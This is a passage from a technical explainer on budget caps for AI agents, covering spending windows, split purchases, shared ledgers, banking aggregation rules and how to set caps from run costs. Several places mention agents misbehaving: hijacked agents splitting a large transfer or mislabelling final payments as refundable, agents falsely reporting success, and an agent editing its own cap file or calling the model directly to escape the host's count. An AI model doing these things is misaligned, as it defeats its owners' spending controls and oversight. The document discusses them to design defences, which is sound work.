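| Tokens | Use of the model | Paid searches and rented servers; also price, since an output token on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 100 times as much as a cached one |
| Tool calls | Loops that repeat a step | The size of each call, which might send one e-mail or run a script that sends thousands |
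| Wall-clock time | Runs that hang or drag on | Speed: the ledger agent ran up about $50,000 in under an hour |
| Messages sent | Floods of mail | The number of recipients, and what the message gives away |
| Records changed | Bulk damage to data | Importance: one record may hold the bank details for the whole payroll |

The exact definition of what is counted also matters. "Records changed" can mean the number of distinct records or the number of changes. The ledger agent seems to have made its 15,000 calls over a single corrupted record, so a cap on distinct records would have counted only one. Ten sub-agents that work in parallel for an hour use ten hours of paid work but only one hour of elapsed time. An agent that waits overnight for a person's approval uses many hours of elapsed time and almost nothing else.

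In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) count how much access an agent holds and for how long. In their example, read permission for a resource uses 1 unit of budget a minute, write permission uses 3, and permission to change the resource's settings uses 9. These rates rise when the agent has handled private data or untrusted text, and again when it keeps asking for more access.

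Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated attack, in which a malicious instruction makes a coding agent open one private code repository a minute. After eight repositories, the agent has too little budget left to open a ninth. Its budget runs out soon afterwards, and it loses access to the eight, having held each for 11 to 18 minutes. But the researchers acknowledge that an agent can leak a repository in seconds. In their simulation, a separate rule prevents the leak by barring an agent that has read private data from posting in public.

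### Fixed windows, sliding windows and buckets

A cap on a run applies only to that run. An agent that works every day also requires an hourly, daily or monthly limit, and how that limit renews affects how much the agent can use.

The simplest method is a fixed window, a counter that resets to zero at set times. If the limit is 100 e-mails an hour and the counter resets on the hour, an agent can send 100 at 10:58 and another 100 at 11:01. That makes 200 in three minutes, though neither hour's count exceeds 100. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, gives this doubling as the method's main weakness.

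A sliding window removes the doubling. The host stores the time of every e-mail and, before sending another, counts those from the last 60 minutes. If the agent sends 100 e-mails at 10:58, it has to wait until 11:58 to send another. Guan calculates that a service with a million users and a limit of 100 would need 800 MB of memory for a sliding window and 16 MB for a fixed one. For a company with a thousand agents, the sliding window would take less than a megabyte, so memory is rarely a good reason to accept the doubling.

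The third method is the token bucket, whose "tokens" have nothing to do with the text that models read and write. Each agent has a balance of at most b units. Every action uses one, and the balance refills at r units an hour until it reaches b again. An agent with an empty balance has to wait. Over any stretch of time t, the agent can use what was in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, plus what flowed in, which is at most r·t:

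actions in time t ≤ b + r·t

To limit an agent to 100 e-mails in any hour, the owner must keep the sum of the bucket size b and the hourly refill r at or below 100. Setting both to 100 would allow 200, because the agent could send 100 at once from a full bucket and another 100 as it refills. With b = 20 and r = 80, the agent can send 20 e-mails immediately and then one every 45 seconds, up to 20 + 80 × 24 = 1,940 over a full day. A bucket suits an agent that works in short bursts, because the owner can set the size of the burst separately from the long-term rate.

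With any of these methods, the total grows for as long as the agent keeps working. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), a paper on agents that pay from crypto wallets, gives the example of a daily allowance of p that lasts seven days and so authorises 7p in total. Someone who approves "$50 a day" for a week-long errand has approved $350, perhaps without realising it.

Ye and Tan mention a costlier case from late 2025, in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000, or about $3 a minute. A daily cap of $1,000 would have reset every midnight and allowed $11,000 in spending, while a $1,000 cap on the whole run would have stopped the agents within six hours.

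Operators can set limits over two periods at once, a short one to limit speed and a long one to limit the total. In AWS Clean Rooms, a service in which companies analyse each other's data, the owner of a table can limit the number of analyses per day, week or month, set a lifetime limit, or do both (AWS, 2025). According to *ActWithin* (2026), AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, likewise lets a user set a cumulative budget and a maximum number of payments. With a long limit, though, an agent that uses up its monthly allowance on the 3rd is idle for four weeks unless someone intervenes.

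### Fifty purchases of $99

Many limits on agents apply to one action at a time. A company might let its purchasing agent buy anything up to $100 without approval. If that is the only limit, the agent can make fifty purchases of $99 and spend $4,950.

Dividing work among agents, accounts or days can also take spending past the intended limit. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that two agents with permission to buy one item each will buy two. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the same example and suggests that the agents reserve purchases from one shared allowance. An agent with a $250 limit on both a company card and a supplier account can spend $500, and an agent with a daily limit can finish a large order the next day. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that a series of valid payments can go beyond what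 the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing.

An agent can break a spending limit through small steps without being dishonest. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies under two company rules: no purchase above $100 without approval, and no more than $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the first rule, but together they come to $270, which breaks the second. The agent was only buying what the office needed, but the host checked purchases one by one and kept no total. More accurate checks of each purchase would not have helped, because each was acceptable on its own.

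Checking a total can also fail if the host does it too early. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer's rule sends any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the customer passes. A later document adds $75,000, and nobody repeats the check. A purchasing agent could create the same problem by getting approval for an order and then adding items, so the host should check the amount the agent is about to commit.

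Asking a person to approve every action isn't a practical substitute. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks. The agent might make hundreds of changes within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests.

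### Many agents, one trigger

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents at one company. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 a day. On an ordinary day the agents bought at different times and stayed within that amount. Then a supplier's price jumped, which gave every agent a good reason to buy at the same time. The company could recover about three quarters of a typical purchase's value, so only the remaining quarter counted as a loss.

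Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times. Every purchase was within its agent's limits, yet the company exceeded its $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, spending 2.4 times that amount on average. When the host checked a shared budget before each purchase, the company stayed within its limit every time.

The excess grew to 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000. These figures are less dramatic than they look, because Mohammadi kept the company's limit at $250,000 as the fleet grew. Losses rose in proportion to the number of agents, so raising the limit at the same rate would have kept the ratio at about 2.4. A company could still make this mistake. Ten agents were safe under the same individual limits, so a company that tested ten and then launched a thousand would have about a hundred times as much at risk without changing any settings.

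The result depends on agents acting together. Mohammadi looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public agent tests. In one test, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outward action. The runs came from a benchmark rather than a working fleet, but they suggest that using separate agents gives poor protection against a shared mistake.

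Mohammadi also tested hijacked agents that deliberately split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders. The individual limits let the whole amount through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the orders were, and $200,000 when no agent could use more than 5% of it.

### Whose actions to add together

Banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. In the United States, a bank has to report any cash transaction above $10,000, a threshold that dates from 1972. To stop customers from avoiding a report by making two deposits of $6,000, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the continuously updated eCFR, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of the bank's domestic branches count as a single institution.

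This works only if the bank can tell who "the same person" is. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes office, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows that one person made both deposits, it has to report $11,000. Banks start by presuming that two companies with one owner are separate, but they can add the companies' deposits together if the two share staff and premises or pay each other's bills.

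Agents raise the same question, because one agent can start others. If every new sub-agent gets a fresh allowance, the parent can raise its own limit by delegating. Parkinson and colleagues avoid this by attaching the budget to the owner's credentials, so all the owner's agents draw on one balance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings for a chain of agents, including limits on computing cost and irreversible actions, and allows them only to shrink as one agent delegates to the next. But shrinking each agent's ceiling doesn't limit the total. An agent with $100 could give $90 to each of ten sub-agents, authorising $900 in all. The host must also keep a total for the whole chain or, as Ye and Tan require, ensure the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than the parent's.

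The second requirement is a shared ledger. An older FinCEN ruling concerns a customer who hands cash to one outlet of a money-transfer company and, on the same day, gives $7,000 to another. Neither outlet knows about the other transaction, but the licensed company they both act for knows about both. An agent's tools are often in the same position as the outlets. The e-mail tool counts e-mails, the payment tool counts payments, and each copy of the agent may have its own counters. In Mohammadi's design, the host checks each action against the balances of the agent, its workflow and the whole company, and allows the action only if all three balances are large enough. The host checks the balances and reserves the amount in one step, as in Khan's fix for sub-agents that share a budget.

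The ledger should record what happened, not what the agent reports. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance process in which any application with three or more problems goes to a senior person. An agent finds four. Later steps resolve one as an address error, remove one as a duplicate and dismiss one as too small to matter. Each step is within its authority, but the final count is one and nobody senior sees the file. A host that counts e-mails should take the number from the mail server's log, since an agent's summary might describe thirty messages as one announcement.

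Even with good records, the banks' rule has a gap because it uses a fixed window of one business day. Someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report. Congress addressed this with *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (govinfo), which makes it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in serious cases.

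A ban on evading limits would be a weak control on agents. It would not have covered the office-supplies agent, which was not trying to evade anything, and criminal penalties do not deter software. An agent that receives the error "order exceeds $100" could also split the order because that is the quickest way to finish its task. An operator can tell the agent not to do this, but a limit on the total works whatever the agent's reason for splitting.

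### A running total on Wall Street

In stock markets, small actions can add up quickly when no program keeps a total. The market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block single orders of an unreasonable price or size, as well as orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset total.

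Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had failed to connect such a total. On August 1, 2012, it switched on new trading software, but one of its eight servers still had an old program. That program broke a customer's order into small pieces and sent them to the market. It had once counted the shares already bought so that it would stop when the order was filled, but years earlier Knight had moved the counting to another part of its system. The program therefore kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million.

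The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would not have blocked them. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. At the average pace, the firm passed $2 million in about a second, and it ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

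### Adding up unlike things

Traders can add up their positions because every share has a price, but an agent's actions, such as sending an e-mail or deleting a file, have no obvious common unit. Mohammadi compares a cancelled draft order, a completed purchase and a signed long-term contract. Each is one action, but the draft costs nothing and the contract may bind the company for years. A cap of ten actions would be too strict for drafts and too loose for contracts.

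Privacy researchers have a precise answer to a similar problem. One statistic about a group reveals little about any member, but a long series of statistics can reveal almost everything. Under differential privacy, the owner of the data adds random noise to each answer and assigns the answer a cost, ε. Including or removing one person's data can change the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The costs of k answers then add up:

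total privacy loss ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

If each answer counts as 0.1 against the budget, a single answer can shift the odds by at most 11%. A hundred such answers could shift them by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a limit on each question gives little protection without a limit on the total. The sum is an upper bound even if someone chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, or if several people pool what they learn. Tighter bounds exist for long series of answers. AWS's Clean Rooms budget is cruder because it counts every analysis as one, however much the analysis reveals.

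Mohammadi prices an agent's actions by the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery. Because that loss is uncertain, the price is set at an amount the real loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation, this was 52% of a purchase's value. When some payments were refundable and others final, this pricing let agents do 1.8 times as much business by value as a simple cap on total spending.

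These prices don't add up as reliably as privacy losses, because ε is a worst-case bound and Mohammadi's price is not. Suppose an agent signs two unrelated contracts, each with a 4% chance of losing $100,000. Each contract alone has a 96% chance of losing nothing, which is above the 95% threshold, so its price is zero. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which is above the 5% that the price ignores. The correct price for the pair is therefore $100,000, but the ledger would add the two separate prices and record zero.

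Wrong prices caused most of the failures in Mohammadi's simulations. When prices were half the correct level, the company went over its limit in 32% of runs, and nothing in the ledger showed it. When hijacked agents passed off final payments as refundable, the overrun rate rose to 77%. A market shock that cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25% caused overruns in 59% of runs. Prices four times too high blocked all but 5% of the proposed business. Mohammadi recommends setting uncertain prices high because an operator will notice blocked work much sooner than hidden risk.

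Few companies have the data to price every action like this. For most, a rougher scheme is probably good enough, with one budget in dollars, separate limits on e-mail recipients and changed records, and a very low limit on anything that nobody can undo. With separate limits, nobody has to decide how many e-mails equal one deleted file. But an agent could use up every allowance at once, so the owner should check that the combined worst case is tolerable.

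### The innocent work that a broad sum stops

The more activity a total covers, the more harmless activity it includes. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that banks filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of those through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies told the auditors that large combined reports on unrelated people were useless, and some banks found the rules on combining transactions unclear. The reporting threshold is part of the problem. It would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. At that level, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

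The volume has stayed high, at about 21.5 million in 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). In September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

The ban on splitting did more direct harm. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit of the US tax agency, found that people and businesses had earned the money legally in 91% of the 278 investigations where its source was clear. They included jewellers, restaurant owners and petrol stations, and investigators often seized their money because of the pattern of deposits alone. In 54 cases the owners had a reasonable explanation, which investigators mostly failed to look into. The agency had changed its policy in 2014 after public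 complaints. Likewise, a series of small purchases by an agent is weak evidence of wrongdoing. If the total is too high, a host can refuse the next purchase without treating the earlier ones as an attack.

When a bank counts cash deposits broadly, the main burden is paperwork, because reporting a deposit doesn't stop it. A hard cap on a broad total does stop work. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared budget allowed all the routine purchases before the price jump but only 14% of the purchases attempted after it, although each agent had a sound reason to buy. Once the day's budget was gone, ordinary purchases also had to wait until the next day. Doubling the budget allowed more of the purchases after the jump but put the company over its real limit in 33% of runs. A hijacked agent could also block the others by spending the shared budget before they can.

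Smaller limits inside the large one reduce this damage. When one workflow in the simulation went out of control, a workflow running normally on the same budget completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the total raised that to 89%. With a company limit of $250,000, each workflow could spend up to $150,000. Two such limits add up to more than $250,000, but the company limit still applies if both workflows are busy on the same day.

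An operator can also set a limit that blocks only some kinds of use. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and the models they use, in which each budget rule specifies the people it covers, the spending it counts, the period, the threshold and the response. An employee who uses up the allowance for the most expensive models can switch to cheaper ones. That keeps people working, but controlling the total bill requires a separate limit across all models.

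Some legitimate work will still exceed any total. Parkinson and colleagues send such requests to the owner, who can grant extra credit for that task alone. Mohammadi's version lets a designated authority approve up to 50 further actions per period from a separate, recorded allowance. This restored 93% of the work after the price jump and added $75,000 of risk, which the company had chosen to take. The number of approvals also needs a limit, or an agent could get past the budget by asking often enough.

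## Setting the level from the costs of past runs

After deciding what to count, an owner has to choose a limit. Measuring how much uninterrupted runs use is a better starting point than guessing.

### Measuring runs before capping them

The owner first runs a sample of real tasks without a cap, or with a safety limit that stops stuck runs but is high enough that few runs should reach it. For each run, the host records the cost, the outcome, the kind of task, the model and its settings, and whether the safety limit ended the run. The owner then plots the costs and sets the cap at a quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which 99 runs in 100 stay below. Anthropic suggests the 99th percentile as a starting point for its advisory budgets. When the work or the model changes, the owner measures again.

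Measuring the 99th percentile of run costs takes many runs. In a sample of 100, the chance that no run exceeds the true 99th percentile is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, in which case even a cap set at the highest cost in the sample would be too low. It takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. For the 95th percentile, about 60 runs are enough.

The sample should contain requests as people really write them. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave a coding agent five real software problems, each described in a dozen ways. Cutting a detailed description down to a short statement of the user's need raised the cost by about 30% on average and by 115% on one problem. A cap based on carefully written test requests would therefore be too low.

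The owner also needs an independent check of success, because agents can wrongly report that they succeeded. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) checked for success by inspecting the files and records that each run left behind.

Expert judgement is a poor substitute for measuring token use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need for each problem. Of the problems expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. Models also predicted their own token use poorly. The correlation between forecast and actual tokens never exceeded 0.39, and the forecasts were consistently too low.

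### How widely costs vary

Tasks can differ in cost by a factor of a hundred. The UK AI Security Institute found that the average cost per run ranged from under $1 to nearly $100 across one set of security challenges. Smékal's five problems had median costs between 11 cents and $1.16.

Repeated runs of the same task vary less, but still considerably. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times. The most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) ran 33 tasks ten times on each of two versions of the code. The run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest, and on one task the ten runs ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million. Smékal ran each combination of problem, description and reasoning effort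 15 times, for 2,700 runs in all. About two thirds of these repeats should fall within a factor of 1.34 of the typical cost.

These three results agree closely. Costs cannot fall below zero and have a long upper tail, so people often model them with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, measures the spread. Smékal's factor of 1.34 corresponds to a σ of 0.29. If costs are lognormal, a 2.5-fold gap among ten runs implies a σ of about 0.30, and a twofold gap among four implies about 0.34. The spread between tasks is much wider. The median costs of Smékal's five problems have a σ of about 0.97, although five is a small sample.

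The 99th percentile of a lognormal cost is the median multiplied by e^(2.33σ), which is about twice the median when σ is 0.3 and about ten times when σ is 1. An owner who can tell tasks apart can set much tighter caps. For Smékal's cheapest problem, a cap at twice the median would be about 22 cents. A single cap for all five problems, at ten times the middle problem's cost, would be about $4.70, and a loop on the cheapest problem could waste all of it. But the extreme cases show that real costs have longer tails than a lognormal, so a cap at exactly twice the median would stop more than one run in a hundred.

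Before averaging, Trivedi and Schmitt dropped the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% away from the median. That makes sense for comparing averages, but an owner setting a cap needs the data from those runs most.

A cap on each person has to allow for even more variation. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. One weekly total in ten was more than 5.3 times the median, and the heaviest users were mostly the same people from week to week. A weekly cap at that level would keep stopping those people. Setting fairer caps from job titles or output would be hard, since all the available records of people's work explained only 38% of the differences in spending between engineers.

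### Whether expensive runs succeed

Failed runs usually use more resources than successful ones. When Alier Forment and colleagues tested a single task, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), failed runs took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of problems.

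Hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often, so a run's length alone doesn't show that it is failing. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) separated the effect of difficulty from that of length, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 problems. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same problem, the successful agents took slightly more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. Better agents may check their work more.

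Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same agent on each problem. The success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent reopened and re-edited the same files more often. So a run that has cost somewhat more than usual is not much more likely to fail, but the extra spending probably isn't helping.

Without a cap, a failing run ends only if the model stops on its own, and models are bad at detecting that they can't solve a task. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens per problem on 100 problems that no model solved than on 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million. In *SWE-smith* (2025), 53% of one agent's failed runs ended at a limit on cost or steps, and average cost rose strongly as the limits went up. For an agent like that, the cap the owner sets determines how much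 a failure costs.

### When another dollar is worth spending

A percentile tells the owner how many runs a cap will stop, but not whether stopping them saves money. That depends on what success is worth. If a person would otherwise do the task for $60, a success is worth roughly $60. Call this value V. Let h(c) be the chance of success per further dollar among runs that have spent c dollars and are still going. One more dollar then brings an average benefit of V × h(c), so it is worth spending while

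h(c) > 1/V

If V is $60, the next dollar is worth spending only if it has at least a 1.7% chance of leading to success. The formula leaves out money already spent because stopping won't recover it.

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) suits this rule because it reports success rates under several spending caps. Agents had to find a security flaw in a real program, prove that it existed and repair it, on 615 tasks with a 90-minute limit. With Gemini 3 Pro, raising the cap from $5 to $10 raised success from 17.4% to 22.6%. Of every 100 runs, 17.4 had succeeded within the $5 cap, so at most 82.6 continued past it, and together they could spend at most another $413. The 5.2 extra successes therefore cost at most about $79 each. The table gives this upper bound for each model and each increase in the cap.

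| Rise in the cap | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | $250 | $50 | $23 | $21 |
| $1 to $2 | $62 | $28 | $26 | $13 |
| $2 to $5 | $33 | $58 | $43 | $48 |
| $5 to $10 | $54 | $2,240 | $69 | $79 |

If a repair is worth $60 to the owner, these bounds suggest a cap of $10 for Opus and $5 for the other three models. The $2,240 figure is very imprecise because it rests on about one extra success in 615 tasks, but raising the cap by $5 clearly added almost no successes for Sonnet.

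Opus shows where the rule can mislead. Its first dollar almost never brings success, so an owner who applied the rule from the start would stop every run at once. The rule works only where the chance of success per dollar keeps falling. Otherwise the owner has to compare whole caps, choosing the c that gives the largest value of

V × (share of runs that succeed by c) − (average spending under a cap of c)

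If V is $60, a $1 cap on Opus loses up to 76 cents per run, while a $10 cap gains at least $2.13.

Average cost per success can also hide how much more the extra successes under a higher cap cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports 117 runs of DeepSeek v4 Flash on hacking challenges, each capped at $2.10. It estimates the effect of an $0.80 cap by counting only the successful runs that cost $0.80 or less. The success rate was 76.1% under the lower cap and 86.4% under the higher one. The higher cap added about 12 successes for $18.45, or roughly $1.50 each, compared with an average of 34 cents per success under the lower cap. On separate tasks that involved investigating break-ins, doubling the cap to $4.20 raised the same model's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

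### What an old cap hides

An owner can use Kassianik and colleagues' method to test a lower cap on old records without paying for new runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) does the same with token limits. The method assumes that the agents didn't know about the cap, since a model that sees its budget may pace itself differently. The method also can't show what a higher cap would have achieved. If a run stopped at $10, its record doesn't show whether the run would have succeeded at $11 or failed at any cap.

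A cap can cut off many runs that would otherwise have finished. In *CyberGym-E2E*, more than half of Opus 4.5's runs hit the $10 cap, and removing it raised the success rate from 19.2% to 34.1%. With the later Opus 4.6, on a larger set of 920 tasks, the rate rose from 37.9% to 62.6%. Smékal at first stopped runs after 60 rounds, which cut off 112 of them. When Smékal reran those with a limit of 120, 108 finished. A higher limit doesn't always help, though. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents improved substantially when a budget of 5 million tokens was no longer enforced, but many weak results were unrelated to the budget.

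If more than 1% of runs hit the old cap, the measured 99th percentile will be the old cap. Leaving out the stopped runs is worse, because each new cap is then calculated from data that the previous one has already trimmed, so the cap keeps falling. With a median of $1 and a σ of 1, the first cap at the 99th percentile is $10.24, the second is $7.81 and the third is $6.59. If the owner revised the cap monthly, the twelfth cap would be $3.35 and would stop 11% of runs, even though the work had not changed.

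*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a mild form of this problem. It bases each model's budget on the model's average use in runs without a budget, but can include only the runs that finished before reaching a safety limit. If the unfinished runs were the longest, the average is too low.

To keep measuring the high end of the cost distribution, the host can give a random 2% of runs a much higher cap, say $50. At 1,000 runs a day, these 20 runs would normally add about a dollar a day, and would cost at most $1,000 in total if they all got stuck. The owner then calculates the percentile from the successful runs in this group.

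### A thousand runs a day

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs a day and their costs are lognormal, with a median of $1 and a σ of 1, which is about the spread across Smékal's problems. The mean is e^(1/2), or $1.65, which is higher than the median because a few runs are expensive. The 95th percentile is e^1.645, or $5.18, and the 99th is e^2.326, or $10.24.

A $10.24 cap stops about ten runs a day and saves about $50, or 3% of the bill. If all ten runs would otherwise have finished, the cap is not worthwhile, because each run would have had about a 26% chance of finishing for each further dollar spent. Stopping a run at that point makes sense only if success is worth less than $4.

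A cap is useful because some runs will never finish. Suppose that one run in a hundred is stuck for good. Among runs that have spent $20, only about one in eight is healthy, and the next dollar has a 2% chance of producing success. By the stopping rule, $20 is the right cap when success is worth about $50. At $30, the chance is 0.4%, so success would have to be worth about $250 to justify that cap. Making success five times as valuable raises the cap by only half, so even a rough estimate of V is useful.

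Stuck runs also distort the percentile, so the owner should calculate it from successful runs only. If 1% of runs never end, the 99th percentile of all runs will be whatever safety limit the owner chose for the test.

If a broken tool makes every run loop until it reaches the $10.24 cap, the owner pays $10,240 for the day. A daily cap can be far lower than that, because high and low costs largely cancel out over many runs. One run's cost has a standard deviation of $2.16. For n independent runs, the standard deviation of the total is √n times as large, or about $68 for 1,000. An owner can set

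daily cap = n × mean + k × √n × standard deviation of one run

With k = 3.7, the daily cap is about $1,900, compared with normal spending of about $1,650 a day. Chance alone would almost never push spending that high. If runs arrive evenly and every run starts looping at midnight, the cap stops them after 186 runs, or about four and a half hours. If the looping starts at noon, the cap stops it in about two and a half hours. In both cases, the daily cap prevents most of the excess spending that the per-run cap alone would have allowed.

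The calculation depends on runs being independent, and they often aren't. A slow outside service or a batch of difficult work can make many runs expensive on the same day. If ρ is the correlation between the costs of any two runs, the standard deviation of the total is

standard deviation of one run × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A correlation of only 0.01 between the costs of runs raises the standard deviation of the daily total from $68 to about $227. The $1,900 cap would then stop the agent on about one day in seven with nothing seriously wrong. An owner with a few months of records should therefore measure how much the daily totals vary instead of calculating that variation from the costs of single runs.

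The cap also becomes too low as the number of runs grows. With 15% more runs, spending on an average day reaches $1,900, which takes about seven weeks at 2% growth a week. Agarwal and colleagues mention that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. The owner can let the daily cap rise with the number of runs, but then a fault that repeatedly starts the same job would also raise the cap, so the number of runs needs a limit as well.

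### When the model, price or settings change

A dollar cap is right only for the conditions in which the owner measured the costs behind it. If prices double and nothing else changes, the example's $10.24 cap on each run stops 51 runs a day, and ordinary spending reaches the $1,900 daily cap by mid-afternoon. If prices halve, the cap on each run stops only one or two runs a day, and a fault can add more than $1,000 to the day's spending before the daily cap stops it.

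Settings can affect the cost of a run more than prices do. In Smékal's tests, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum multiplied the typical cost by 4.8. In the example, that increase would make a $10.24 cap stop more than one run in five. Alier Forment and colleagues gave the same task to one small model through seven agent programs. The model completed it with all of them, but the most expensive cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. A cap based on the costs of runs in one program may therefore be useless in another.

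Token use also differs between models. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on average, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. People also switch models quickly. At JetBrains, a new model accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks of its arrival, so a yearly review of the level would come far too late.

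The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models gain disproportionately from extra computing, and that a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models could use more than 10 million tokens. A cap that once stopped mostly runs that were unlikely to succeed may stop promising ones after a model upgrade, even if prices stay the same.

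Before changing the model, the owner can run the same set of tasks on the old and new versions and multiply the cap by the ratio of the new median cost to the old. This keeps the cap at the same percentile if the shape of the distribution stays the same, but if only the new model can finish some tasks, the owner needs to check the most expensive runs again. A single run can give a rougher estimate. In a test on five coding problems with one model, Smékal used one run costing 11 cents to predict a new problem's average cost under other descriptions and effort levels. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without that run. The prediction had to be multiplied by 1.9 to cover the true average in 90% of cases, and a cap on single runs has to be higher still because costs vary between repeats.

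Between reviews, the owner can check whether the cap still fits by counting stopped runs. In the example, about ten runs a day should hit the cap. A day with 20 stops or with none would be very unusual if costs had not changed, so either is a reason to measure them again. An owner who wants to lower a limit on AWS may have to wait, because the lowest limit AWS allows depends partly on recent spending.

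### Costly actions with no history

None of this works for an action that an agent has rarely or never taken, such as sending a large payment or deleting a customer's account. A clean record proves less than it seems to. If an agent has taken an action n times without harm, the true rate of harm, p, could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. After 300 harmless payments, as many as 1% of payments could still be going wrong. If each bad payment loses $50,000, that is an average loss of $500 per payment.

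For such actions, the owner can start from the loss that the business could bear:

maximum number of actions = tolerable loss ÷ worst loss from one action

A company that could stand to lose $20,000 a week might let its agent make four irreversible payments a week of up to $5,000 each. The loss stays within $20,000 even if all four go wrong for the same reason, so the limit doesn't rely on past data or assume that errors are independent. If the company couldn't absorb even one mistake, as is probably true of deleting the main customer database, the cap is zero and a person has to approve each request.

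The host can record each approval request, the person's decision and what happened afterwards, and the owner can raise the limit as the record grows. The record is less useful if people approve almost everything without looking, and it has to be started again when the model changes.

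## Enforcing the cap outside the agent

Once an owner has chosen a cap, something outside the model has to block any call that would exceed it. Telling the model its budget isn't enough. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often overran tight token budgets.

### Four places for the check

A model call starts in the host, may pass through a gateway that the company's teams share, goes to the model provider and then appears on a bill. An owner can put a check at any of these points.

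The host has the most detailed record of what is about to happen, including which sub-agent is acting, on which task and with which tool, so it can apply a separate limit to each. Docker's software, for example, lets a developer name a budget and choose which agents draw on it. But a host counts only what passes through it, so Docker's budgets don't cover agents that run in an outside program. A model with no listed price also adds nothing to the dollar total, although the software displays a warning. The developer sets the cap in a file, and an agent with permission to edit that file could change it. If the agent can also read the host's key for model calls, it can call the model from its own script, and the host won't count those calls.

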